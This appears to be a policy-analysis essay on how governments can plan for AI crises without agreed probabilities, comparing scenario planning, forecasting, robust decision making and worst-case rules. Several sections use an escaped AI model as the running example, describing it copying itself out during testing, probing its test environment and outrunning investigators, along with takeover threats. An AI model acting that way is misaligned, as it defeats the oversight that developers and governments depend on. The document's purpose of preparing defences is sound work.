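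The two sets show how quickly opinions about plausibility change. The slowest future in the 2023 set, "AI Disappoints", became Slow Burn because the analysts no longer expected AI to disappoint outright. Even in Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. "AI Wild West" became Open Frontier, and its capability score fell from 3 to 1 because the analysts now count that future as a slowdown. They merged two scenarios about advanced and unpredictable AI into Take-Off. They also added Augmented Growth because they wanted a better balance of risks and opportunities, having deliberately left out any largely favourable future in 2023.

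Slow Burn may have become less likely since June, because METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that progress at the company has sped up. Progress could still slow after 2028, as the scenario assumes. Officials have no agreed way to record the change in likelihood, because nobody gave Slow Burn a probability.

### Testing a policy against Slow Burn and Take-Off

The Government Office for Science advises officials to test a policy in every scenario, find where it fails and look for changes that help in more than one scenario. It also advises them to separate what they can do themselves from what depends on other people.

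Take the £20 million programme for finding escaped models and shutting them down. Suppose it relies on AI companies to report an escape, on investigators to trace the model, and on court orders that make cloud providers switch it off. The scenarios suggest how each part might work:

| Part of the programme | Slow Burn | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|
| Companies report an escape | Several countries have strong developers, so the duty must cover foreign companies too | A US public-private partnership controls the leading system, and warning signs look like isolated faults |
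| Investigators trace the model | AI tools help defenders keep up with attackers | Britain gets the leading system months late, so investigators have weaker tools than the model they are chasing |
| Courts order a shutdown | Most businesses that use AI rent cloud computers, and few depend on it heavily | AI controls critical systems, so a shutdown could cut off essential services |

In Slow Burn, the programme works but is rarely needed. The most common problems are AI agents deleting files by mistake and criminals hijacking agents, so officials might widen the investigators' job to include hijacked agents. In Take-Off, all three parts of the programme are likely to fail, and ministers would have to fix them before 2029. They could order hospitals and power companies to practise working without AI. Britain would need American agreement to get earlier access to the leading system, and this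 would be easier to secure before an arms race began.

Tracing hijacked agents would be useful in both futures, so officials might fund that first. They can decide this without knowing how likely Take-Off is.

The Government Office for Science also deals with low-probability, high-impact events by letting officials add a sudden shock to any of the scenarios. A policy that everyone expects to work might fail, a trend might stop, or something unexpected might happen. In one of its examples, AI systems pass the safety checks that government and companies agreed on, but the checks prove inadequate because nobody can test a general system in every possible use.

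### High-impact/low-probability analysis

Scenarios about the whole future of AI are too broad for studying one event in detail. Intelligence analysts have a narrower method called high-impact/low-probability analysis, which appears in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a guide from 2009. *A Tradecraft Primer* groups it with devil's advocacy and other ways of challenging an accepted view. For the escaped model, the analysis might go like this:

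1. **Define the outcome.** An AI model runs for 30 days on computers that its developer does not control.
2. **Trace plausible paths to it.** The model might find a security flaw during testing and copy itself out. Or a thief might steal the model, run it on rented computers and lose control of it.
3. **List signs for each path.** If the model is likely to get out by itself, testers might first see it probing the limits of its test environment. If a thief is involved, the company might see an employee downloading unusually large files.
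4. **Ask what would prevent it.** The company could limit how much data leaves its network, which would block both paths. Cloud providers could check the identity of anyone renting thousands of chips, which would help mainly against the thief.

In a scenario exercise without probabilities, analysts assume that an outcome could happen and don't have to estimate how likely it is, which makes it easier for them to speak up. According to a 2013 CIA guide, analysts hesitate to warn because they fear crying wolf, being wrong, upsetting a consensus or annoying their superiors. An analyst whose manager has ordered the exercise can describe a danger without claiming that it is likely.

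Planning with scenarios that carry no probabilities also suits events that analysts are bad at forecasting. *Limits of Prediction*, an essay in the CIA's journal, argues that analysts do quite well at extending present trends, but even the most experienced might as well guess when forecasting a break from the norm.

*High-Impact Low-Probability Analysis*, a short summary of the technique, supports it with three events that analysts had thought unlikely: the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and the attacks of 11 September. These examples show that dismissing unlikely events can be disastrous. But readers can't judge from them how often the technique would have helped, because the list leaves out the unlikely events that never happened.

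### How scenarios mislead planners

Every detail added to a story such as AI 2027 makes it less likely, but a detailed story often seems more likely than a vague one. Scoblic and Tetlock give the example of people who think a war with China over a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause.

Planners may also focus on one scenario and neglect the others. Montgomery and Nelson cite a finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for surprise attacks led governments to keep missiles ready to launch at short notice, which made accidental war more likely. A government that thought only about losing an AI race could make a similar mistake by cutting safety tests to save time.

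Writing several scenarios helps, but users can still drop the ones they don't like. The Department of Health and Social Care tested its policies against Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It left out both slow futures because it assumed AI would be highly capable and wanted to study how the health service would use it. That assumption may prove right, but the department effectively gave the slow futures a weight of zero without having to justify it, because the scenarios carried no probabilities.

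Frightening stories also cause what psychologists call probability neglect, in which people react to how bad an outcome would be and stop asking how likely it is. President Clinton increased spending on defence against biological weapons after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel whose premise was biologically implausible. Montgomery and Nelson expect stories of AI doom to distort planning in this way. They recommend including ordinary scenarios as well as exotic ones, and asking experts to check that the events in them could happen.

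### Budgets without weights

Planners who avoid all these biases still have to decide how much to spend. If one policy works better than the alternatives in every scenario, they can choose it without assigning probabilities. Otherwise, they have to compare a gain in one future with a loss in another.

Suppose a department can afford only one of two programmes, each costing £20 million. One would prevent £10 billion of damage in Take-Off and do nothing in Slow Burn. The other would prevent £500 million of damage in Slow Burn and do nothing in Take-Off. If these are the only two futures that matter, the Take-Off programme is the better choice whenever:

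chance of Take-Off ÷ chance of Slow Burn > £500 million ÷ £10 billion = 1/20

The department needs to know whether Take-Off is at least a twentieth as likely as Slow Burn. That doesn't require exact probabilities, but the scenarios include none at all. Underwriters would have to estimate the missing probabilities before they could price each scenario.

Sarma and colleagues favour planning without agreed odds, but they warn that people can use the threat of catastrophe to justify almost any level of spending, and that money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones.

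### Linking scenarios to short-term forecasts

Scoblic and Tetlock propose keeping the scenarios and adding forecasts. Philip Tetlock led a team in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and his best forecasters scored 30% better than career CIA analysts who had access to secret information. But even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away. They also need questions that pass the "clairvoyance test", which a question like "Will AI threaten British interests?" fails because someone who could see the future would still have to ask what it meant.

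Scoblic and Tetlock break each long-term scenario into a cluster of precise short-term questions. Their example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, ranging from "Triumphant" to "Imploding". Signs of a triumphant China would include economic growth above 10% in 2023 and control of a particular island in the South China Sea by the end of 2020. One answer would be weak evidence, but if forecasts for the whole cluster moved in the same direction, American officials might rethink their strategy.

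A cluster for telling Take-Off from Slow Burn might include these invented questions:

- Will METR report a model with a 50% time horizon of more than a month by the end of 2027? A "yes" would point towards Take-Off.
- Will the US government own a controlling stake in OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2028? A "yes" would point towards Take-Off.
- Will Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together report lower capital spending for 2028 than for 2027? A "yes" would point towards Slow Burn.

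Suppose officials think Take-Off is one-fiftieth as likely as Slow Burn, so they choose the Slow Burn programme. They also think METR is three times as likely to report a month-long time horizon if the world is heading for Take-Off than if it is heading for Slow Burn. If METR does report one, Take-Off becomes three-fiftieths as likely as Slow Burn. That is above one-twentieth, so the department should switch programmes.

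Intelligence agencies have long kept lists of warning signs, such as large troop movements that might come before an attack. Scoblic and Tetlock argue that question clusters have several advantages over such lists. Analysts who expect an attack tend to see signs of it everywhere, and precise questions make this harder to do. Analysts are also bad at judging which events will prove important, so a varied set of questions is safer than a single sign. A forecast can also change before anything has happened. If good forecasters raise the chance of an event from 10% to 20%, officials can act on that straight away.

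Officials need indicators that don't all rise for the same reason. If one unusually good model raised METR's time horizon and several other test scores at once, officials who treated each result as independent evidence would greatly overestimate the chance of Take-Off.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has tried a simpler version of the method. Its *Future Indices* describes how the centre chose measurable quantities that bear on broad scenarios and collected forecasts of them on its platform, Foretell.

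Scoblic and Tetlock's proposal addresses the complaint about budgets only by bringing probabilities back. Forecasters can be scored on the short-term questions, but someone still has to supply the starting odds of 1 in 50 and the factor of three, and neither can be checked that way. Still, two officials who disagree about Take-Off can agree in advance which results should change their minds. But in Take-Off, AI overtakes experts in 2029, so a question that closes at the end of 2027 could leave a government little more than a year to act on the answer.

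## The case for building response capabilities that serve many futures

Mengesha and colleagues want governments to start preparing for AI crises before forecasters agree on which one is coming. They argue that officials can work out what a government must be able to do in a crisis far more easily than they can predict which crisis will happen.

Whether an AI model escapes on its own or someone steals it, the government needs the ability to find it and the legal power to shut it down. It would need both even if forecasters were wrong by a factor of ten about how likely either route is, so building these capabilities is more useful than planning around one route.

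Other AI safety measures also depend on governments being able to respond. Some developers have made "if-then commitments" to take certain precautions if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability. The European Union and California already require developers to report serious incidents, and New York will follow in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the commitments nor the reporting rules specify the government's part. An agency that hears about an escaped model can do little if it can't confirm the report, trace the model or order a shutdown.

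### Robust decision making

The approach comes from robust decision making, a method that RAND researchers developed. Instead of forecasting the future and choosing a policy to suit it, planners start with a policy and search for the futures in which it fails. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe how a water supplier in Southern California used the method. Its 2005 plan relied on more groundwater and recycled water, and ignored climate change. Two years later, RAND helped the agency test it:

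1. List the options, the goal and the things that could vary. The agency wanted to keep its total costs, including the cost of shortages, less than 20% above its original estimate. Rainfall, the price of imported water and the success of its own recycling could all vary.
2. Run the options through many futures. The researchers tried 200 combinations of assumptions in a computer model, and the 2005 plan missed its cost goal in about 120.
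3. Find out what the failures have in common. The plan failed when rainfall dropped by at least 10%, less of the rain soaked into the ground, and climate change hit imported water harder than expected. It did reasonably well unless all three happened together.
4. Revise the options. The agency considered recycling more water and storing more from wet years.
5. Agree on signs for review. Every five years, the agency would compare supply with demand and take further action if the gap had passed a preset limit.

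The five-yearly check by itself cut the number of failures from about 120 to about 30, and the early spending on recycling and storage brought it down to 25. The agency didn't have to settle how dry California would become, and Lempert and colleagues report that even customers who doubted climate change supported the plan. Nobody estimated how likely each of the 200 futures was, so the original 120 failures do not mean a 60% chance of failure.

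### Dutch flood planning

The Dutch government plans its flood defences using four scenarios for climate and population. *Freshwater shortages and more flooding* (2024), a report by the national water authority, Rijkswaterstaat, finds that the country must do more in all four just to keep its present standard of protection, so the authority can start that work without choosing between the scenarios.

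Officials leave many later decisions open. According to the Delta Programme's *The approach*, they review the strategy every six years, and a "Signal Group" of scientists and statisticians advises each year on whether anything has changed. The group's warning that the sea might be rising faster than expected led a minister to set up a research programme in 2019.

Dutch flood protection is still expensive, even though planners have kept their options open. DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reports that the official in charge, in the latest review, called for spending on water to at least double from about 1% of GDP (just over €11 billion a year). He wants preparations to replace the storm barrier near Rotterdam to start now, and he expects climate change to cause some damage however much the country spends.

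Dutch planners also have more time than AI planners. *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support* (Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker, 2016) applied robust decision making to a simplified stretch of Dutch river, where one of the best signs of climate change was the 30-year average number of low-water days. AI changes so much faster that reviewing AI policy every six years would be nearly useless.

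### How Mengesha and colleagues chose their scenarios

Water planners have computer models that turn rainfall into shortages. AI planners have nothing comparable for an escaped model, so Mengesha and colleagues relied on human ratings. They chose four classes of threat and asked three yes-or-no questions about each:

| Threat class | First question | Second question | Third question |
|---|---|---|---|
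| Loss of control | Do only a few people or organisations have the AI? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? | Does the user have authority to use AI this way? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? | Does the user have authority to use AI this way? | Do only a few people or organisations have the AI? |
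| AI and cyber attacks | Does someone intend the outcome? | Do only a few people or organisations have the AI? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, and the researchers looked for a published scenario to fit each combination in each of the four classes. That gives 32 scenarios, although the paper elsewhere refers to 28 and 29. If several scenarios fitted the same combination, the researchers chose the most severe. They wanted the crises to be as varied as possible and did not consider how likely they were.

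### How they rated response capabilities

They defined a response capability as a function applied to a target. "Contain" is a function and "computing power" is a target, so one response capability is containing computing power, which would include switching off rented computers. They listed 65 of these. For each scenario, a rater answers five questions about a response capability:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for it?
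- Deployable: could a competent government use it in time without preparing specially?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it because nothing else could do the job?
- Effectiveness: would it have a negligible, partial or major effect on the crisis?
- Externalities: would using it do low, significant or severe harm to others?

The answers depend on when the government acts, so raters divide each scenario into a series of moments. They judge effectiveness at the first moment when the action is needed, a well-meaning government would know this and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. They also assume that the government lacks the response capabilities it would need before acting but has the ones it would need afterwards. For a shutdown of rented computers, they assume the government has no special means of detecting the escape but has a good way to restore services once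 the danger has passed.

The researchers then applied five decision rules. Under each rule, a response capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it passes:

| Rule | What a response capability needs to pass |
|---|---|
| No-regret | At least a partial effect, without severe harm to others |
| Decisive-only | A major effect, without severe harm to others |
| Do-no-harm | At least a partial effect, at a cost only in money and effort |
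| Load-bearing | At least a partial effect, and no substitute |
| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten humanity's existence |

An invented example shows how the choice of rule matters. Suppose a government can afford either a permanent crisis team that includes AI companies and foreign regulators, or the staff and legal powers to shut down rented computers. It considers four scenarios:

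| Scenario | Severity | Crisis team | Shutdown power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model escapes | Existential | Partial effect, low harm, replaceable | Major effect, significant harm, no substitute |
| AI agents attack the power grid | National | Partial effect, low harm, replaceable | Partial effect, significant harm, replaceable |
| Terrorists use AI to start an epidemic | Global | Partial effect, low harm, no substitute | Not applicable |
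| Officials use AI to rig an election | National | Partial effect, low harm, replaceable | Not applicable |

Under the no-regret rule, the government would choose the crisis team, which passes in all four scenarios, over the shutdown power, which passes in two. Under the worst-case rule, only the escaped-model scenario counts, so the government would choose the shutdown power because it passes there and the team does not. Neither rule accounts for the cost of each option, and Mengesha and colleagues accept that their method produces a rough ranking and not a budget.

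### What the pilot study found

The researchers had time to rate only 13 of the 65 response capabilities, each at most twice, and they did the rating themselves. Rating all 65 against 28 scenarios would mean judging 1,820 pairs, with up to five questions about each pair. They describe the results as illustrations of the method, and one more rater could change the capabilities' ranking.

Two kinds of coordination ranked highest under most of the rules: institutional mobilisation (getting the responsible agencies working) and joint action with other countries. If a full study found the same, governments could start on both before agreeing how cautious to be. The main exception was the decisive-only rule. Coordination helps a little in most crises but rarely ends one, so institutional mobilisation passed in just 4% of scenarios under that rule. Containing deployment (cutting off a model already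 in use) came first, passing in 32%.

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 response capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, while some biological scenarios needed only a few. The researchers conclude that a government missing one of the 12 would be no better off than a government with none. That is a strong conclusion to draw from so few ratings, and 12 was the maximum, so some loss-of-control scenarios needed fewer. But the 52 response capabilities outside this group of 13 might add to the number needed.

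The ratings also suggest that governments could not improvise most of what they would need. Twelve of the 13 response capabilities generally required preparation. The gap between what the scenarios called for and what a government could improvise was larger for loss of control (62%) and concentration of power (57%) than for biology (38%) and cyber attacks (36%). Health agencies and cyber security teams already exist, but there is no service for catching escaped AI models.

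As inexpensive first steps, Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead agency for each class of crisis and check that they have working contacts with AI companies, their suppliers and foreign regulators. Britain already reviews its 23 national response capabilities in a National Capabilities Assessment, but no department is responsible for working out which others an AI crisis would require.

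### Whether the choice of scenarios brings likelihood back in

Critics can object that planners who refuse to estimate likelihood still have to choose scenarios, and will choose the ones they consider likely or frightening. American officials faced this complaint after the 11 September 2001 attacks. The Department of Homeland Security based its planning on 15 scenarios. *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, counted 12 terrorist attacks among them. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The list did not include floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster.

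State and local officials questioned whether the scenarios reflected the real risks. The department replied that it had never meant to rank them by risk. It wanted the smallest set that would cover every kind of response, so it had left out disasters that the country already handled well or whose needs another scenario covered. It drew up more than 1,600 tasks from the 15 scenarios, picked about 300 critical ones and grouped those into 36 response capabilities.

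The capabilities were less weighted toward terrorism than the scenarios were. GAO found that 30 of the 36 were useful for natural disasters and accidents as well as terrorism. Search and rescue teams, for example, do much the same work after a bomb as after an earthquake. The differences were greatest in prevention, where every capability on the list concerned terrorism. This supports the idea that planners who prepare for the wrong crisis can still build the capabilities needed to respond to the one that happens. But the auditors checked only what was on the list, so it could have lacked a response capability needed only for floods, and the count would not have shown it.

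The department's spending matched the scenarios more closely. It gave state and local governments $11.3 billion over four years, mainly to prepare for terrorism. Local officials told the auditors that the department put too much emphasis on terrorism, and they tried to buy equipment they could also use in ordinary emergencies.

Mengesha and colleagues cite the American list as a warning. They respond by fixing their yes-or-no questions in advance and covering every combination of answers, so that anyone can see what they included. They admit that another team would have chosen other questions. They also preferred crises with a clear beginning and picked the more severe scenario whenever they had a choice. Most of their scenarios fit the British government's Take-Off future, and only about 14% fit Slow Burn. They reply that each scenario could happen in at least two of the five British futures,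 but this shows only that the scenarios are possible. A minister who expected Slow Burn would, using these scenarios, still prepare mostly for crises that belong to a different future.

Research on water supply suggests that the choice of scenarios can change an analysis's conclusions. Quinn and colleagues' *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (2020) compared several sets of scenarios for the same river basin in Colorado. The DMDU Society's *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020) explains that one set drew on recent history, another on climate change and another on evidence of the distant past. The researchers got different rankings of which water users were most secure, even though none of the sets included probabilities.

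### Specialised means for the worst cases

General preparation may also fail in the worst crises. A major hurricane was one of the 15 planning scenarios, and Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in August 2005, weeks after the auditors finished their report. The White House review concluded that the country's usual approach worked well in most emergencies but not in catastrophes like Katrina.

The AI ratings support the same conclusion. Nine of the 13 response capabilities were useful in scenarios of global catastrophe. The other four, which came up only in existential scenarios, were for containing computing power, models, deployment and infrastructure. A government that built only the capabilities useful in most futures could end up able to coordinate a response very well but unable to shut down AI systems.

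Supporters can answer that the list has only four items, so a government could build the general response capabilities and then add those four. It could also start with the hardest cases. Sarma and colleagues write that planning for demanding scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. That seems right for the power to shut down rented computers, which would help against criminals' AI agents as well as an escaped model.

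The finding that some scenarios need 12 response capabilities at once is a harder objection to answer. If a government builds all 12 and each independently has a 90% chance of working when needed, the chance that they all work is 0.9¹², or about 28%. If it builds only the two kinds of coordination, the chance of success is zero. If the ratings are right, the first few capabilities would help in many smaller crises but do nothing about loss of control until the set was nearly complete.

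### Equal weights

Counting every scenario once is itself a judgement about what matters. Each of the four threat classes supplies about a quarter of the scenarios. If the researchers had split cyber attacks into two classes of eight scenarios each, cyber attacks would have made up two-fifths of the total with no change in the danger. Because self-improving AI is one of the yes-or-no questions, it features in half of the planned loss-of-control scenarios, however likely it is. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this but fear that adding weights would bring back the forecasting problem they wanted to avoid.

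Planners can instead leave the weights open and find out which ones would change the decision. RAND did this in 2007, when Congress was considering whether to renew the government's terrorism insurance programme. Lempert and colleagues describe how researchers ran a model with thousands of combinations of values for 17 uncertain quantities. The two that mattered most were the chance of an attack costing more than $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would pay for afterwards. Two government bodies had concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay none of those losses. The programme saved money at almost any other share, so Congress didn't need to forecast exactly how much it would pay, and it renewed the programme.

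Officials could test the invented matrix in the same way. Under the no-regret rule, the crisis team passes in every scenario, so no set of weights puts the shutdown power ahead, and officials could stop arguing about how likely each crisis is. But the team comes out ahead only because the rule counts a partial effect the same as a major one. An official who cares mainly about the escaped model would have good reason to reject that.

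## The case for letting the worst outcome decide

On the most cautious view of planning, avoiding an irreversible outcome should come before getting good results on average when nobody knows how likely that outcome is. A government that overspends on an AI crisis team can cut the budget next year, but it may be unable to recover from losing control of a powerful enough AI system.

### Three rules for the same decision

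Suppose a government can do nothing about a possible AI catastrophe, prepare to respond to one, or halt the development of the most dangerous systems. These are invented losses, in billions of pounds:

| Option | Loss without a catastrophe | Loss with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 2,000 |
| Prepare | 10 | 210 |
| Halt | 150 | 150 |

Preparing costs 10 and cuts the damage from 2,000 to 200. Halting gives up benefits worth 150 but rules the catastrophe out.

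To compare expected losses, a planner needs a probability. If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.3%, doing nothing is cheapest:

- Do nothing: 0.003 × 2,000 = 6
- Prepare: 10 + 0.003 × 200 = 10.6
- Halt: 150

Under the worst-case rule, also known as maximin, the planner ignores probability and picks the option with the least bad worst case. The worst cases are 2,000, 210 and 150, so the planner halts.

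The least-regret rule doesn't need a probability either. Regret is how much more an option costs than the best option in the same circumstances. The best option is to do nothing if there is no catastrophe, which costs 0, and to halt if there is one, which costs 150.

| Option | Regret without a catastrophe | Regret with a catastrophe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,850 | 1,850 |
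| Prepare | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Halt | 150 | 0 | 150 |

The planner picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is to prepare.

Preparing also has a lower expected loss than doing nothing once the chance of catastrophe, p, is high enough:

2,000p > 10 + 200p, so p > 10 ÷ 1,800, or about 0.56%

Halting has the lowest expected loss only above 70%.

All this assumes that preparation works. If the catastrophe were human extinction, a crisis team might make no difference. Preparing would then have a loss of 2,010 in the bad case and a largest regret of 1,860, so a planner using the least-regret rule would halt. Halting would also have the lowest expected loss at any probability of catastrophe above 7.5%.

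### When the worst-case rule makes sense

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has studied when regulators should use the worst-case rule. His paper *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) uses an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A gives you either $100 or a bullet, and option B gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. B is the sensible choice if you know nothing about the chances, but A may be better if you know that the chance of the bullet is one in ten million.

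Sunstein starts from three conditions set out by the philosopher John Rawls, under which the rule is reasonable:

- The planner has no reliable probabilities.
- The planner cares little about the gains that the safe option gives up.
- The other options could lead to an outcome that is almost impossible to accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible. Sunstein thinks the condition about gains is too strict to be much use, because real precautions usually require giving up something people care about. In his version, the rule makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the two options' possible gains are not hugely different, and the safe option does not lead to very large losses.

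By these standards, the table strongly supports preparing but only weakly supports halting. Preparing costs 10 and improves the worst case by 1,790. Halting instead improves it by only another 60 and costs an extra 140 if no catastrophe occurs.

Sunstein warns that removing AI's worst cases would also remove extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. His earlier article *Maximin* (2020) concludes that the rule is generally a bad idea for regulators, and that a small chance of a "miracle" can matter as much as a small chance of disaster. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more evidence would be unwise, and he gives AI as one example.

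Economists have objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow the worst-case rule. Sunstein replies that this assumes the person knows the probabilities. His reply is weaker when planners know a range for the probabilities. If they are sure the chance of catastrophe is between 0.02% and 0.05%, paying 150 to avoid a loss of 2,000 does look extreme.

### Ruin ends all later gains

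A different argument for caution applies even when planners know the probabilities. Suppose a gambler repeatedly bets all their money, with a 90% chance of tripling it and a 10% chance of losing it all. Each bet multiplies the average result by 2.7, but the chance of still having any money is 35% after ten bets and about 0.5% after fifty. The average keeps rising because the few gamblers who never lose become extremely rich.

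*The Precautionary Principle* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) argues that the worst possible outcome should decide how societies handle some risks. It separates ordinary harm, which is local and recoverable, from ruin, which is irreversible and spreads through a whole system. The paper accepts cost-benefit analysis for ordinary harm but wants societies to avoid ruin whatever they must give up to do so. Humanity has only one history, so no better outcome elsewhere can make up for its extinction.

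The argument is strongest for risks that people take repeatedly. A 0.3% chance of ruin from each new generation of AI systems would add up to about 26% over a hundred generations. If the danger comes only once, during the change to much more capable AI, the total stays at 0.3%.

It is also hard to tell in advance which risks could lead to ruin. Taleb and his co-authors applied their argument to genetically modified crops, and the philosopher Jon Elster used the worst-case rule against nuclear power. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date.

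### Weitzman's result on fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman found that extreme outcomes can also take over an ordinary cost-benefit calculation. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. He made three main assumptions:

1. An extra pound is worth more to poorer people. If C is future consumption as a share of today's, a typical formula makes the pound's value 1/C². At a tenth of today's consumption, it is worth 100 times as much as now.
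2. Planners have to estimate from limited data how widely the possible outcomes vary. This gives the probabilities a "fat tail", which means that outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse.
3. There is no known limit to how far consumption could fall.

The expected value of an extra pound is the average of 1/C² over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, where C is consumption. Suppose each further tenfold fall in consumption is ten times less likely than the last. At each step, the value of the extra pound rises a hundredfold while the probability falls tenfold, so each step adds ten times as much to the total as the one before, and the total grows without limit. In Weitzman's model, the probabilities eventually fall even more slowly. With a thin tail, they fall fast enough for the total to stay finite.

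In reality, people would die long before consumption reached a millionth of today's level. Weitzman therefore set a minimum, which depends on how much a society values its own survival. Call that value V, measured in multiples of current consumption. With the 1/C² formula, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability p of extinction is:

share = pV ÷ (1 + pV)

If p is 0.5%, the share is 83% when V is 1,000 and 33% when V is 100. Nobody knows the right value of V. The figure of 100 comes from studies of what people pay to reduce their own risk of death, and Weitzman thought the survival of civilisation was presumably worth much more.

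The shape of the tail matters at least as much. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) compares two probability curves for how much the Earth would eventually warm if greenhouse gases doubled. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. For 10°C or more, the thin-tailed curve gives 0.00007% and the fat-tailed one gives 1.4%, 20,000 times as much. Observations of ordinary warming can't show which curve is right.

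William Nordhaus, another climate economist, argued in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that Weitzman's result holds only under special conditions. He showed that the expected loss is infinite only if the harm from falling consumption has no upper limit and either the tail is very fat or people are very averse to losses. He also pointed out that the worst outcomes may not affect a decision if no policy could prevent them.

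Weitzman replied that the infinity was a side issue. An economist can get a finite answer by cutting off the tail, but the answer then depends on where the cut is. His argument seems right, and it also applies to AI, where forecasters have even less data on extreme outcomes. It is a good reason to distrust a confident cost-benefit calculation, but it doesn't show that a government should halt AI. Weitzman wanted planners to consider the fat tails of proposed solutions too. He listed "runaway computer systems" among possible catastrophes but worried more about climate change.

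### Who applies this reasoning to AI

Some writers argue for strong action without claiming that catastrophe is likely. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that the principle is a general principle of international law and that it obliges states to regulate AI when combined with the human right to life. They write that most experts who warn of extinction consider the probability unclear rather than high.

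*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models an imaginary planner who acts for all of humanity. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might choose not to develop AI that can do all human work if some risk remained. Unlimited abundance could outweigh that risk only if the benefits of wealth have no upper limit. Even then, the planner would pay a lot for safety. The decision to give up the technology therefore depends on an assumption about extreme gains, much as Weitzman's result depends on one about extreme losses.

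The best-known call for a halt is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and controllably. The institute lists more than 134,000 signatures. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the first signatories. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reports that they warned of mass unemployment, lost freedom and dignity, and weaker human control. Their demand includes no probability of catastrophe and leaves developers to show that the technology is safe.

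In 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a detailed plan for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Inspectors would monitor large groups of AI chips, and governments would restrict some research. The halt could last for decades.

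They think companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe and that, without reliable safety methods, it would plausibly cause human extinction. Their argument doesn't rely on a low probability of extinction, but they add, for readers who are less worried, that even a 10% chance would be unacceptable.

At 10%, expected loss alone could justify a halt. In the table, the expected loss is 200 for doing nothing, 150 for halting and only 30 for preparing, so a supporter of a halt also has to argue that preparation would fail. Scher and colleagues argue that it would, because they expect some AI-enabled attacks to be too hard to defend against and think humanity could not recover from a takeover. If preparation has no effect, its expected loss rises to 210, and halting has the lowest expected loss of the three.

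### The worst cases of a halt

A halt has its own worst cases. People could die of diseases that better AI would have helped cure, or a less careful country could build superintelligence in secret. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein argues that a strict precautionary principle gives no guidance because it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing.

The table leaves out this problem because it assumes that halting always works. If a rival could still cause the catastrophe, the worst case for halting would be 150 + 2,000 = 2,150. The worst-case rule would then favour preparing.

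Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up useful AI and end America's technological lead. They agree that the United States would achieve little by stopping alone, since a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, so they want global enforcement, starting with sanctions and going further if necessary. Under the plan, people could keep using existing AI, and developers could continue with specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But they admit that secret projects might defeat the agreement, and that the political will to sign it does not yet exist.

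They also recognise that governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they think the present course is more dangerous because superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

Supporters of a halt can argue that it would only delay medical cures, whereas extinction is final. Humanity would still get the cures, but too late for patients who die during the halt. The comparison therefore depends partly on how long the halt lasts and how much it reduces the danger, and a planner can't judge either without some estimate of likelihood.

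### Tiny chances of vast harm

Under the worst-case rule, the planner in the original table halts however unlikely the catastrophe is. If its probability were one in a billion, the expected loss from doing nothing would be £2,000, but the planner would still give up £150 billion by halting.

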